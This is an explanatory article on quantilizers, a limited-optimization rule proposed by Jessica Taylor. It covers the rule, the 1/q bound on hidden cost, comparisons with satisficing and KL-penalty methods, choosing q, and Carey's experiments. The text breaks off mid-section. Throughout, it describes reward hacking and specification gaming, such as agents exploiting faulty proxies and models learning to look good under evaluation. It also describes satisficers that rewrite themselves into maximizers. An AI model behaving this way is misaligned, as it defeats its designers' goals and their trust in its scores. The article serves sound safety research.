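# Quantilizers and the need for a trustworthy base distribution

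## What a quantilizer is and why it was proposed

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing actions, meant for AI systems whose goals their designers cannot specify exactly. The system has a score for each action and a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It picks at random from the best-scoring part of that distribution, say the top tenth, instead of always taking the action with the best score.

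Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a forum post on 28 September 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. Her fuller treatment, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", appeared in 2016 as a paper at AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. The *Quantilization* entry on the discussion forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design that engineers could build.

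### Why the best-scoring action is the suspect one

The usual model of an ideal agent is the expected utility maximizer. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. This would be hard to improve on if the utility function captured everything the designers cared about. But for most tasks nobody knows how to write such a function, so designers supply a proxy utility, U, that only approximates what they want.

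Taylor's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that has the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. This disregard hardly matters for ordinary trading plans, because they do not crash markets. But if one plan quietly earns a million dollars and another earns a million and one dollars by setting off a panic and betting on the fall, a maximizer takes the second plan for the extra dollar, because its score includes no penalty for causing a panic.

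*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, even though people may care a great deal about one of them. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists small examples from practice, including a program that played a boat-racing game by circling forever to hit the same boost, and simulated walkers, bred for speed, that grew long legs and fell over. Making a system more capable does not solve the problem, because the ability that helps it find clever solutions also helps it find loopholes.

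The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Taylor's January 2016 post *Another view of quantilizers* gives a version in which a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In her example, ordinary paperclip factories with higher output tend to benefit their owners more, but a factory that produces an extremely high number of paperclips is probably doing something its owner would hate. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant split the law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paperclip factory is an extremal case, in which a proxy matches the goal over the usual range but not outside it.

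Testing the score against ordinary behaviour may not reveal the fault. Suppose an action comes up once in a million times in ordinary behaviour, and the score overstates its value by a million points. This adds only one point to the average error, so the score would look nearly accurate. But a maximizer takes the action with the highest score, however rare it is, so it may choose this one and get a result a million points worse than its score indicated.

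The problem persists in larger models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in a language model's training, until the model learns to look good under evaluation without meeting the underlying aim. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves from five axioms that any optimized agent will put too little effort into the dimensions of quality that its evaluation leaves out. A quantilizer relaxes one of those axioms, that the optimization is effective. Taylor's proposal limits how hard the system optimizes the score, without correcting the score's faults. Taylor and colleagues class such work as "error tolerance", as opposed to "value specification", the attempt to write better objectives.

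### The rule, step by step

The base distribution, γ, is a probability distribution over actions: γ(a) is the probability of action a. U(a) is the expected proxy score of a. The hidden cost, c(a), is the amount by which that score overstates the action's true value V(a):

c(a) = U(a) − V(a)

In the trading example, the damage from a crash is a hidden cost. The basic theory assumes that c is zero or positive, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates it. Designers can't calculate c; if they could, they would subtract it from U. But they may have some confidence about k, its average under γ. Carey instead adds an unknown "implicit reward" to the explicit one, and the hidden cost is that implicit reward with its sign reversed.

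The last input is a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by U, highest first. It goes down the list, adding up the probability that γ gives each action, until the total reaches q, and discards the remaining actions. The probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to q, so it divides each by q to make them add up to 1. It then draws one action at random using these new probabilities.

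Ties need a little care, because several actions may share the score at which the count stops. Let t be that score: the highest value for which the actions scoring t or more hold at least q of γ's probability. The q-quantilizer then takes action a with probability Q(a), where

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q if U(a) is above t;
- Q(a) = 0 if U(a) is below t;
- Q(a) = s · γ(a)/q if U(a) equals t.

The number s is the fraction of the tied group that fits. It equals the probability left over from q after counting the actions above t, divided by the probability that γ gives to actions exactly at t. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses this version, which shares the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to γ. Carey, following Taylor's paper, lets the designer put tied actions in any order. The most important property holds either way: no action becomes more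 than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. The factor by which a rule multiplies an action's probability, Q(a)/γ(a), is called the action's probability ratio.

Suppose γ gives 100 equally likely plans, whose proxy scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Drawing straight from γ gives an average score of 50.5. A 0.1-quantilizer picks uniformly at random from the ten plans that score 91 to 100, for an average of 95.5. A maximizer always takes the top plan and scores 100. The quantilizer therefore gets most of the maximizer's gain over γ, but it picks the top plan, the one most likely to owe its rank to an error in U, only one time in ten.

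If the score of plan 90 is raised to 91, two plans tie at that score. The nine plans above them hold 0.09 of the base probability, which leaves 0.01 of the top 0.1 for the tied pair. The pair holds 0.02, so only half of its probability is included. The quantilizer therefore picks each of the tied plans with probability 0.05 and each of the nine above them with probability 0.1.

At q = 1, a quantilizer discards nothing and samples directly from γ, so it imitates γ and ignores U. As q approaches 0, it closes in on the top-scoring action among those γ can produce. In the 100-plan example, it makes the same choice as a maximizer for any q of 0.01 or less. Whatever the value of q, it never chooses an action to which γ gives zero probability.

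The fraction q measures probability, not the number of actions or the range of scores. If the hundred plans also included a strange one that γ yields one time in a million and that scores 10,000, a maximizer would always choose it. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose it one time in 100,000, even if its score were a billion. In MIRI's medical example, a system with the goal of lowering cancer rates might score highly by causing some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live to develop cancer. If γ makes such a plan very unlikely, so does a quantilizer with a moderate q. The same cap on each action's probability limits a q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost to k/q.

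### Satisficing, and agents that build maximizers

An older idea for making an agent try less hard is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's name for accepting any option that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that AI systems might work this way. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility meets a threshold.

The weakness of a threshold is that extreme actions can meet it too. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, and that plan may well meet the threshold. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. Capping the utility and continuing to maximize doesn't help either. In an example from *Mild optimization*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, an agent scores 1 if at least one car ends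 up pink and 0 otherwise. A 0.9999 chance of a pink car still beats a 0.999 chance, so the agent always has a reason to use more resources to raise the probability further.

A satisficer can meet almost any threshold by handing the task to a maximizer. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that expected utility is generally at least as high when an agent maximizes as when it only satisfices, so a satisficer that can rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer. A commenter on the post gave an example in which this is the only way to reach the target. A satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips, and a game show offers it a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight. If it wins, the host offers nine, and then ten if it turns down the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expectation before the toss is only 8.5. A maximizer would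 turn down the nine and take the ten, which raises the expectation to exactly nine.

As other commenters objected, a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, so "want" is too strong a word for the general case. But it also has no reason not to change, which is enough to cause concern. Satisficing determines which actions are acceptable, but not which of them the agent will take. In the 100-plan example, a satisficer with a threshold of 91 could take plan 100 every time, or choose something outside the list.

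MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing that can avoid this objection, because it sets the probabilities of actions as well as the standard they must meet. Maximizing may meet a satisficer's standard, but it generally won't match the probabilities a quantilizer requires. If the base distribution γ gives "write a maximizer and let it run" a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does this at most one time in 100,000, however well the maximizer would score. MIRI writes that a quantilizer will avoid delegation if delegation counts as bizarre, but the mathematics shows only that it will rarely delegate. Even this depends on γ. If γ describes the working habits of software engineers, who often use optimization programs, then handing a problem to an optimizer is an ordinary action, and a quantilizer may do it often.

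### The question the rule leaves open

A quantilizer's safety depends on γ, because ranking plans by U does not screen out dangerous ones. A quantilizer rarely crashes the market if plans drawn from γ rarely do. But if one plan in twenty under γ would cause a crash, and those plans also make the most money, they fill half of the top tenth. Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* treats U as an estimate that is accurate on average across γ, so γ describes the range of plans over which the estimate deserves some trust.

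Taylor and colleagues call the choice of distribution the main problem with quantilizers. They want a distribution from which a random action is safe, and a random action from the top 1 per cent will probably complete the task. These requirements are in tension. Random keystrokes in a sealed text file are about as harmless as a base distribution can be, but the best 1 per cent of them will not contain a usable trading plan. A distribution over the plans of brilliant and unscrupulous traders would contain many usable plans, but also some ruinous ones near the top.

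The obvious candidate for γ is what people would do, since most of what people do is tolerably safe and some of it is skilful. But a trusted policy is easily confused with an imitator. The policy is behaviour that someone has grounds to believe safe, such as the conduct of certain careful people, while the imitator is a model trained to predict and reproduce that behaviour. In practice a machine would have to sample from something like an imitator, and the guarantee holds relative to whichever distribution the machine really uses. So whether quantilization makes a safe optimizer easier to build, or only moves the difficulty elsewhere, depends on where a safe γ could come from.

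## The bound on expected cost and its proof

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution γ. MIRI gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most ten times γ's. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is a hundred times. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't require knowing which actions carry the hidden cost.

### From the ratio cap to the bound

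The proof starts from the fact that no action's probability ratio exceeds 1/q. The ratio is 1/q for actions that score above the threshold t, zero for those below it and s/q for those tied at it. The fraction s is at most 1 because the actions scoring t or higher have a total probability of at least q under γ, so the tied actions have enough probability to make up whatever part of q the actions above t don't cover.

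Now multiply each action's probability by its hidden cost and add up:

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a) = k/q

The inequality holds term by term because c(a) is never negative. (A negative c(a) would reverse it, which is why hidden benefits need separate treatment.)

The bound does not depend on the ranking by U. A rule that drew from the worst-scoring tenth of γ would satisfy the same bound, because it would also give each action at most 10 times its probability under γ. This cap provides the safety, and the ranking only determines which actions the rule favors within it.

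The proof assumes that an action has the same cost whoever takes it. If rival trading programs react differently to an order because a machine placed it, the average cost of people's orders is the wrong value of k to use in the bound.

### The same bound for catastrophes

Measuring the harm of a catastrophe in the same units as U is awkward, but the bound can be applied to probabilities instead. Let c(a) be the probability that action a causes a catastrophe. The average of c under γ is then the probability ε that an action drawn from γ causes one. Since c is non-negative, the quantilizer causes a catastrophe with probability at most ε/q, by the same proof.

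If ε is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000. The bound is much higher when disasters are fairly common under γ. One in twenty of the unscrupulous traders' plans would crash the market, so the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is 0.05/0.1, or one half. At q = 0.05 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

### How the worst case arises

A better proof could not reduce the factor 1/q. Suppose that, among the 100 equally likely plans with scores from 1 to 100, plan 100 has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the others have none.

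| Rule | Chance of plan 100 | Expected hidden cost | Expected U | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from γ | 0.01 | 10 | 50.5 | 40.5 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.1 | 100 | 95.5 | −4.5 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | −900 |

The quantilizer's expected cost is exactly ten times γ's. It does far better than the maximizer here but worse than plain imitation, so the bound alone doesn't make quantilizing a good idea. Whether quantilizing is a good idea depends on k and the choice of q.

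The quantilizer's expected cost is lower when the same average cost is placed elsewhere. If plan 50 has the cost of 1,000, then γ still has an expected cost of 10, but the quantilizer has none because it never picks plan 50. If every plan has a hidden cost of 10, all three rules have an expected cost of 10. The quantilizer's expected cost reaches the bound when all the hidden cost lies on actions above its threshold. Goodhart's law gives some reason to fear roughly this arrangement, since an action that U overrates ranks higher than it should.

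1/q overstates even the worst case when q is smaller than the base probability of the top-ranked plan. A 0.001-quantilizer over these plans always takes plan 100, which raises that plan's probability from 0.01 to 1. The ratio is 100, not 1,000, because a probability can't go above 1.

### Why the quantilizer scores highest

This shows only that quantilizers satisfy the bound. In a 2015 post, Taylor proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected score of all the rules that satisfy the bound for every possible cost function.

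The argument begins with the converse of the bound. Suppose a rule P has an expected cost of at most 1/q times γ's for every non-negative cost function c. Choose any action a, and let c be 1 for a and 0 for all other actions. P's expected cost is then P(a) and γ's is γ(a), so P(a) is at most γ(a)/q. Since a could be any action, P must satisfy the ratio cap for every action. In particular, it must never take an action to which γ gives zero probability.

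The quantilizer follows the intuitive strategy for getting the highest average score under the cap: it gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. In the 100-plan example, the cap is 0.1 per plan, so the top ten plans use up all the probability. Moving any of it to a lower-scoring plan reduces the average score.

For a proof that covers every case, let P be any rule that respects the cap, and look at the sum

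Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) · (U(a) − t)

No term in it is negative. For actions above t, the quantilizer already gives the most that the cap allows, so Q(a) − P(a) is zero or positive, and so is U(a) − t. Below t, Q(a) is zero, so neither factor is positive and their product can't be negative. At t the second factor vanishes. The whole sum is therefore at least zero. Because the probabilities in Q and in P each add up to 1, the parts involving t cancel, which leaves

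Σ Q(a) · U(a) ≥ Σ P(a) · U(a)

So no rule under the cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. Another rule can equal it only by dividing the probability differently among actions with equal scores.

The same theorem appears in financial mathematics as a result about conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, say the worst 5 per cent. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, prove that it equals the highest average loss that reweighting the outcomes can produce, provided that no outcome's probability grows by more than a fixed factor. That factor is 1/α, as *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. With the proxy score in place of the loss and q in place of α, the reweighting that produces this maximum is the one that a quantilizer applies to its base distribution.

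The proof by Ang and colleagues also gives a quick way to check the result. For any number b, the average excess is the amount by which U exceeds b on average under γ, counting zero wherever it doesn't. No rule under the cap can have an expected score higher than b plus 1/q times the average excess. With b = 91 in the 100-plan example, nine plans exceed b, by 1 to 9 points, so the average excess is 0.45. Ten times 0.45 is 4.5, so the ceiling is 95.5, which is exactly the 0.1-quantilizer's expected score.

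### The value a quantilizer guarantees

True value is proxy score minus hidden cost, so the bound on cost becomes a floor under true value:

expected true value ≥ expected U − k/q

Carey states the guarantee in this form and credits it to Taylor. If k is 1, the 0.1-quantilizer over the hundred plans guarantees an expected true value of at least 95.5 − 10 = 85.5, while drawing from γ guarantees at least 49.5. If k is 10, the quantilizer's guaranteed minimum is −4.5, and the table above shows a case in which its expected true value is no higher than that.

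Taylor's January 2016 post derives the quantilizer this way. It starts with an estimate, U, of an unknown true value, and assumes that U is off by at most k on average under γ. The agent has to choose a distribution over actions that does as well as possible in the worst case, as though an adversary picked the true value after seeing the choice. The assumption covers errors in both directions, but underestimates don't help the adversary, so only overestimates matter. The problem then has the same form as before, with a non-negative c that averages at most k under γ.

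Suppose the agent uses rule P, and let r be the largest value of P(a)/γ(a) over all actions a. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the hidden cost on an action with that ratio. Since the expected cost under γ can be at most k, that action can have a cost of at most k/γ(a). The expected cost under P is then P(a) · k/γ(a), which equals r · k, so the most P can guarantee is its expected U minus r · k. For a given r, the quantilizer with q = 1/r has the highest expected U, so some quantilizer achieves the best possible guarantee.

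Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, for a value of zero. Acting only some of the time brings no advantage, because the agent should always act if its best guarantee is positive and never act if it is negative. If k is 10, an agent choosing between only the 0.1-quantilizer and doing nothing would do nothing, because the quantilizer's guarantee is below zero.

### Adding a bonus for likely actions

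Many other rules also try to score well while staying close to a base distribution, and several of them look like small variations on the quantilizer. One would have the agent take the action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ · log γ(a)

where λ is a weight that the designer sets. The second term penalizes unlikely actions, so the rule seems to share the quantilizer's caution. But it still picks one action and takes it every time. Over the hundred equally likely plans the penalty is the same for each, so the rule chooses plan 100 and pays the full hidden cost of 1,000, a hundred times what γ pays. With a million equally likely plans the factor could be a million.

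A larger λ doesn't help, because even the most likely action may be very unlikely. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a thousand tosses will typically show about 600 heads, but the single most likely sequence is a thousand heads in a row, which has a probability of about 10^−222. An agent that always produced this sequence would be choosing the "most typical" behaviour, yet the coin would essentially never produce it. Carey points out that when actions vary continuously, each one has probability zero, so a rule that settles on a single action has no guaranteed minimum performance. He adds that the published methods he knew of for combining imitation with reinforcement learning (training by reward) all used weighted sums of the two objectives, and that the losses from these methods can be arbitrarily severe if the reward is wrong.

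### Limits on average divergence

A more serious rival limits how far the whole distribution moves. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a rule P from γ:

KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) · ln(P(a)/γ(a))

The KL divergence of the new rule P from γ is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the probability ratio P/γ. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when P and γ are the same, and infinite if P ever takes an action that γ never does.

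Subtracting λ times this divergence from the expected score differs from adding a log-probability bonus because the divergence also contains the logarithm of P's own probabilities. The penalty therefore also favors distributions that spread probability over many actions. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) show that training a language model on reward alone collapses it into a degenerate distribution, whereas with the KL penalty the target is a Bayesian update of the original model, with the reward as evidence.

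A penalty that makes the agent spread out its choices still doesn't cap the ratio of the agent's probability for a plan to γ's. The strange plan from earlier scores 10,000, and γ yields it one time in a million. An agent that always chooses it has a KL divergence from γ of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. With λ = 10, the penalty is 138 points, while the plan scores over 9,900 points more than any ordinary plan. An agent with this penalty therefore takes the strange plan almost every time, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer takes it one time in 100,000.

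A fixed limit on the divergence has a similar gap, because an average can stay small while one of its terms is extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out the price of shifting a small probability p onto a single action: when p is much larger than γ(a), it is roughly p · ln(p/γ(a)). Suppose γ gives some action a probability of 10^−12 and a rule raises it to 0.1 per cent. The price is about

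0.001 × ln(10^9) ≈ 0.02 nats

and the action is now 10^9 times as likely as before. If all the hidden cost lies on that action, the rule's expected cost is a billion times γ's. The 0.1-quantilizer over the hundred plans has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3 nats. By this measure it has moved more than a hundred times as far from γ, yet its expected cost can't exceed ten times γ's.

The difference is just as large when both rules have the same KL allowance. A rule limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base distribution can raise an action's probability from 10^−12 to about 9.5 per cent, while a 0.1-quantilizer can raise it only to 10^−11.

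A cap on the ratios always implies a cap on KL divergence, but the converse is false. If every ratio is at most 1/q, then the average of their logarithms is at most ln(1/q). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) treats KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest ratio as Rényi divergences of order 1 and order infinity. Rényi divergences of different orders differ in how heavily they weight large ratios, and the divergence between two distributions never falls as the order rises.

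A KL limit gives some protection. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a bad outcome which is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under any policy with a finite divergence from it. They also write that very unlikely bad outcomes remain very unlikely. That is true only if the outcomes are extremely unlikely for the size of the allowance, as the jump from 10^−12 to 9.5 per cent shows. The protection grows with the logarithm of the outcome's rarity, so making a disaster a thousand times rarer under γ reduces the risk only modestly, whereas under a ratio cap it would reduce the bound on the risk a thousandfold.

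Total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, is an even worse choice. Moving 0.1 per cent of probability onto an action adds the same amount to the distance whether the action's probability under γ was one in ten or zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one, the only actions that gain probability under a cap on this distance are those that are optimal for the proxy, which are the actions the designers had reason to distrust.

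Whether a limit on KL divergence from γ also limits the expected score depends on how often γ produces extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. They prove that when U is heavy-tailed under γ, some rule has an expected score as high as you like and a divergence as small as you like. Such a rule can raise the chance of exceeding a very high score x to 100/x, which adds at least about 100 points to the average. If the chance of a score above x under γ is 1/x², the divergence is about 0.002 nats when x is a million and about 0.0000025 nats when x is a billion. If the tail is light, a limit on the divergence does limit the expected score. But relying on this requires knowing that the tail is light, whereas the 1/q bound holds for either kind of tail.

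### What the guarantee assumes about the cost

The optimality result matters because it assumes only that c is never negative and that its average under γ is at most k. It makes no assumption about which actions are dangerous, how large the largest cost is, or whether similar actions have similar costs. It therefore applies even to failures that nobody has thought of. A rule can offer a better guarantee only if its designers know more about c.

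One such piece of knowledge would be a limit on the average *squared* error of the score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) assumes such a limit. The greatest possible harm then depends on the squared differences between two policies' probabilities, each divided by the base probability, rather than on the single largest ratio. For the 0.1-quantilizer over the hundred plans, the paper's formula implies that the proxy can overstate the quantilizer's advantage over γ by up to three times the root-mean-square error. If only the mean cost is known, the corresponding figure is nine times k.

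The factor of three is smaller than the factor of nine, but the two multiply different quantities, and a small squared error is much harder to guarantee than a small mean cost. The one-in-a-million action that U overrates by a million points barely raises the mean cost, but it adds a million to the mean squared error, for a root-mean-square error of at least 1,000. A guarantee of small squared error would therefore already rule out most of the rare disasters that quantilizers are meant to guard against.

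The best rule also changes shape under a different kind of limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) looks for the highest-scoring policy under a cap on the Rényi divergence of some finite order α above 1. When the cap binds, the solution drops every action below a threshold t, much as a quantilizer does, but the actions above it don't share a common ratio. Their ratios are proportional to (U(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1)). At order 2, an action twice as far above the threshold gets twice the ratio. As the order rises, the exponent shrinks towards zero, the ratios level out, and the rule approaches a quantilizer. A quantilizer therefore gives every action it keeps the same ratio, however far its score is above the threshold, because its assumptions are so weak.

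In a 2023 question on LessWrong, Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the upper end of the distribution, where Goodhart's law makes the scores most suspect. Suppose a rule skips plan 100 and draws evenly from plans 90 to 99. Its average score is 94.5, one point lower than the quantilizer's, and its largest ratio is still 10. If the whole hidden cost lies on plan 100, skipping that plan raises the expected true value from −4.5 to 94.5. But if the cost lies on plan 95, both rules have an expected cost of 100, and the trimmed rule does one point worse because of its lower average score. Trimming makes sense for designers with evidence that the hidden cost is concentrated in the highest-scoring plans. Designers who know only the average cost under γ can't tell which plans carry it, so the untrimmed quantilizer gives them the better guarantee.

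## What a narrower quantile gains and what it risks

Choosing a smaller q raises a quantilizer's expected proxy score, but it also raises k/q, the limit on its expected hidden cost. Making the quantile ten times narrower makes this limit ten times higher, whatever γ is. How much the score rises depends on how often γ produces actions with very high scores.

### How fast the score rises

Suppose scores under γ follow a normal distribution. The average score of the top fraction q is then φ(z)/q standard deviations above γ's average, where z is the threshold in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For q = 0.1, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.176, so the gain is 1.76 standard deviations.

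The table shows this gain alongside the average scores for two distributions with longer tails. The chance of a score above x is e^(−x) under the exponential distribution and 1/x³, for x above 1, under the power law.

| q | Limit on cost | Normal: gain in standard deviations | √(2 ln(1/q)) | Exponential: average score | Power law: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
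| 0.1 | 10k | 1.76 | 2.15 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 100k | 2.67 | 3.03 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000k | 3.37 | 3.72 | 7.9 | 15 |
| 10^−6 | 1,000,000k | 4.95 | 5.26 | 14.8 | 150 |

Narrowing q from one in ten to one in a million raises the limit on cost 100,000-fold. The gain less than triples with normal scores, and the average score rises only about 46-fold with the power law.

The formula √(2 ln(1/q)) gives a quick estimate of the gain when scores are normal. The estimate is always too high, by 22 per cent at q = 0.1 and by 6 per cent at q = 0.000001. This is because a q-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from γ, and the formula gives the largest gain that any rule with that divergence could get from normal scores.

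No tail can keep up with 1/q for ever, as long as γ's average score is finite. Take scores that are never negative. The top fraction q contributes q times its own average to the average of the whole, and this contribution shrinks towards zero as q does. The guaranteed true value, expected U − k/q, is the same thing as

(contribution of the top fraction − k) / q

Once the contribution drops below k, the guarantee is negative, and dividing by a smaller q makes it more negative. So if k is above zero, pushing q towards zero is almost never the best choice. It could be the best choice if γ's average score is infinite, which would be unusual, or if the top action is fairly common under γ. In the 100-plan example, the probability ratio stops growing at 100, so the loss stops growing too.

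The choice of q is easy in two cases. If k is zero, no action that γ can produce has a hidden cost, and the designers may as well take the top-scoring one. If every action has the same score, a smaller q gains nothing, so they should imitate γ.

### The best q for a given k

Suppose U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under γ. The top fraction q then runs from 1 − q to 1, so its average is 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed true value is

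G(q) = 1 − q/2 − k/q

The slope of G is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero at q = √(2k). At that point the two subtracted terms are equal, and G is 1 − √(2k). For k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.90, compared with 0.495 for imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer would also guarantee only 0.495, because the extra hidden cost it might incur is as large as its gain in score over imitation.

The same calculation works for any distribution of scores. Widening the quantile slightly adds actions that score t, the threshold, which raises the guarantee if t is above the current guarantee and lowers it if t is below. The best q is therefore the one at which the threshold equals the guarantee, as it does here, where the top tenth starts at 0.9. Equivalently, designers should set t so that the average excess of U over t under γ, counting zero for actions below t, equals k. If k is so large that no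 threshold does this, imitation has the best guarantee.

If scores are normally distributed, this condition justifies a narrow quantile only when k is very small. A q of 0.1 is right when k is about 0.047 standard deviations of the score. A q of 0.01 needs a k of about 0.0034, and a q of 0.001 needs about 0.00028. To justify a quantile of one in a million, designers would have to believe that γ's average hidden cost is about two ten-millionths of a standard deviation. It is hard to imagine evidence that could support such a figure.

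Underestimating k does more damage than overestimating it. Suppose the designers in the evenly spread example believe that k is 0.005 and set q to 0.1. If k is a twentieth of their estimate, their guarantee is about 0.95, compared with about 0.98 for the ideal q. If k is twenty times their estimate, the guarantee drops to −0.05, whereas a q of 0.45 would have given 0.55. This is a reason to choose a wider quantile than the best estimate of k suggests.

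The calculation changes if no single action's hidden cost can exceed some limit C. The expected cost then can't exceed C either, however narrow the quantile, so a maximizer in the same example is guaranteed 1 − C. With k = 0.005, that guarantee is better than the best quantilizer's if C is below 0.1. Quantilizing is better only when a single action could do much more harm than the average one, which is the situation Taylor had in mind.

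### When the worst case does not happen

All of this assumes the worst about where the hidden cost lies. If c is independent of U, the top tenth of actions has the same average hidden cost as the whole of γ. The expected cost is then k for every q, so narrowing the quantile doesn't increase it.

More often, the distribution will probably fall in between, with many ordinary actions, fewer that are skilled but harmless, and a very few that score highest by exploiting a fault in U. Suppose that γ yields an ordinary plan 90 per cent of the time, a skilled plan 9.9 per cent and an exploit 0.1 per cent. These score 10, 50 and 100. Only the exploits have a hidden cost, of 1,000 each, so k is 1.

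| q | Expected U | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.05 | 1 | 13.05 |
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 2 | 16.1 |
| 0.1 | 50.5 | 10 | 40.5 |
| 0.01 | 55 | 100 | −45 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Here q can be too high or too low. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer still picks mostly ordinary plans, so it is safe but not very useful. At q = 0.01, one choice in ten is an exploit. At q = 0.1, it does about three times as well as imitation. This good middle range exists only because the skilled plans are harmless and far more common than the exploits. If exploits were the only plans that scored above 10, lowering q would always make things worse, and the remedy would be a better U.

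The cut-off could instead be based on score, with the action picked at random from those within, say, 10 per cent of the best score. This rule would rarely select mediocre plans, but in this example it would keep only the exploits, which hold a thousandth of γ's probability, and so make them a thousand times more likely. A score-based cut-off makes more sense when the designers know the highest possible score and have made sure that a safe plan can nearly reach it. For example, they might ask a machine for one paperclip, give no credit for extra ones, and leave steel and simple tools within its reach. If people can see a safe way to do the job, there are probably many similar plans that are equally safe.

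But designers see only the column for U. Suppose the rare plans that score 100 are real breakthroughs with no hidden cost. The scores are the same as before, but a q of 0.001 is now the best choice in the table, with a true value of 100, instead of the worst, at −900. A forum post, *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, concludes from cases like this that there is no principled way to set q. The curve of true value against q may have several peaks, and it may drop sharply in one possible world and not in another. Nobody can plot it without a full definition of true value.

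This is right about the q that would actually do best. The worst-case guarantee can still pick out a q, because it needs only k and the distribution of scores. But with k at most 1, designers who relied on it would choose a q of 0.1 and give up about half of the possible value if the rare plans turned out to be breakthroughs. They would also still need to make a claim about hidden costs to set k, although that claim is one number rather than a whole curve.

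Carey tested this on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxy rewards. In a driving task, a car had to get from a valley to a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In a hopping task, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward. In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, which left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. Carey trained imitators on recordings of people playing, and quantilizers on only the best-scoring recordings, with q as low as 0.01.

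Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them each time. In the hopping task, the 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation, but wider quantiles made little difference. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the driving and pinball tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because it was the only task in which the proxy score could never be lower than the true score.

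Part of the explanation may be a shortage of data. Carey had 3,835 recordings for the hopping task but only 380 for pinball, so the top 1 per cent of the pinball recordings is about four games. A network trained on four games approximates the theory's distribution poorly, and Carey lists this kind of approximation among the reasons the guarantees may fail in practice. Three small tasks are limited evidence, but they suggest that a quantilizer can easily beat a maximizer with a bad score and has more trouble beating a decent imitator.

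### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues, contains the most detailed analysis of how true value changes as the quantile narrows. It treats the score as true value plus a random error, or U = V + c in the notation used here, except that c can now be negative as well as positive. Kwa and colleagues keep only actions that score at least t, and let t rise. They describe this as a possible model of a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. It is also exactly a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability of those actions under γ.

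The assumption here is that the error c is independent of the true value, which doesn't make c independent of the score U. Since U includes c, actions with a large positive error tend to score high, so selecting for high U selects for error as well as true value. The question is how much it selects for each.

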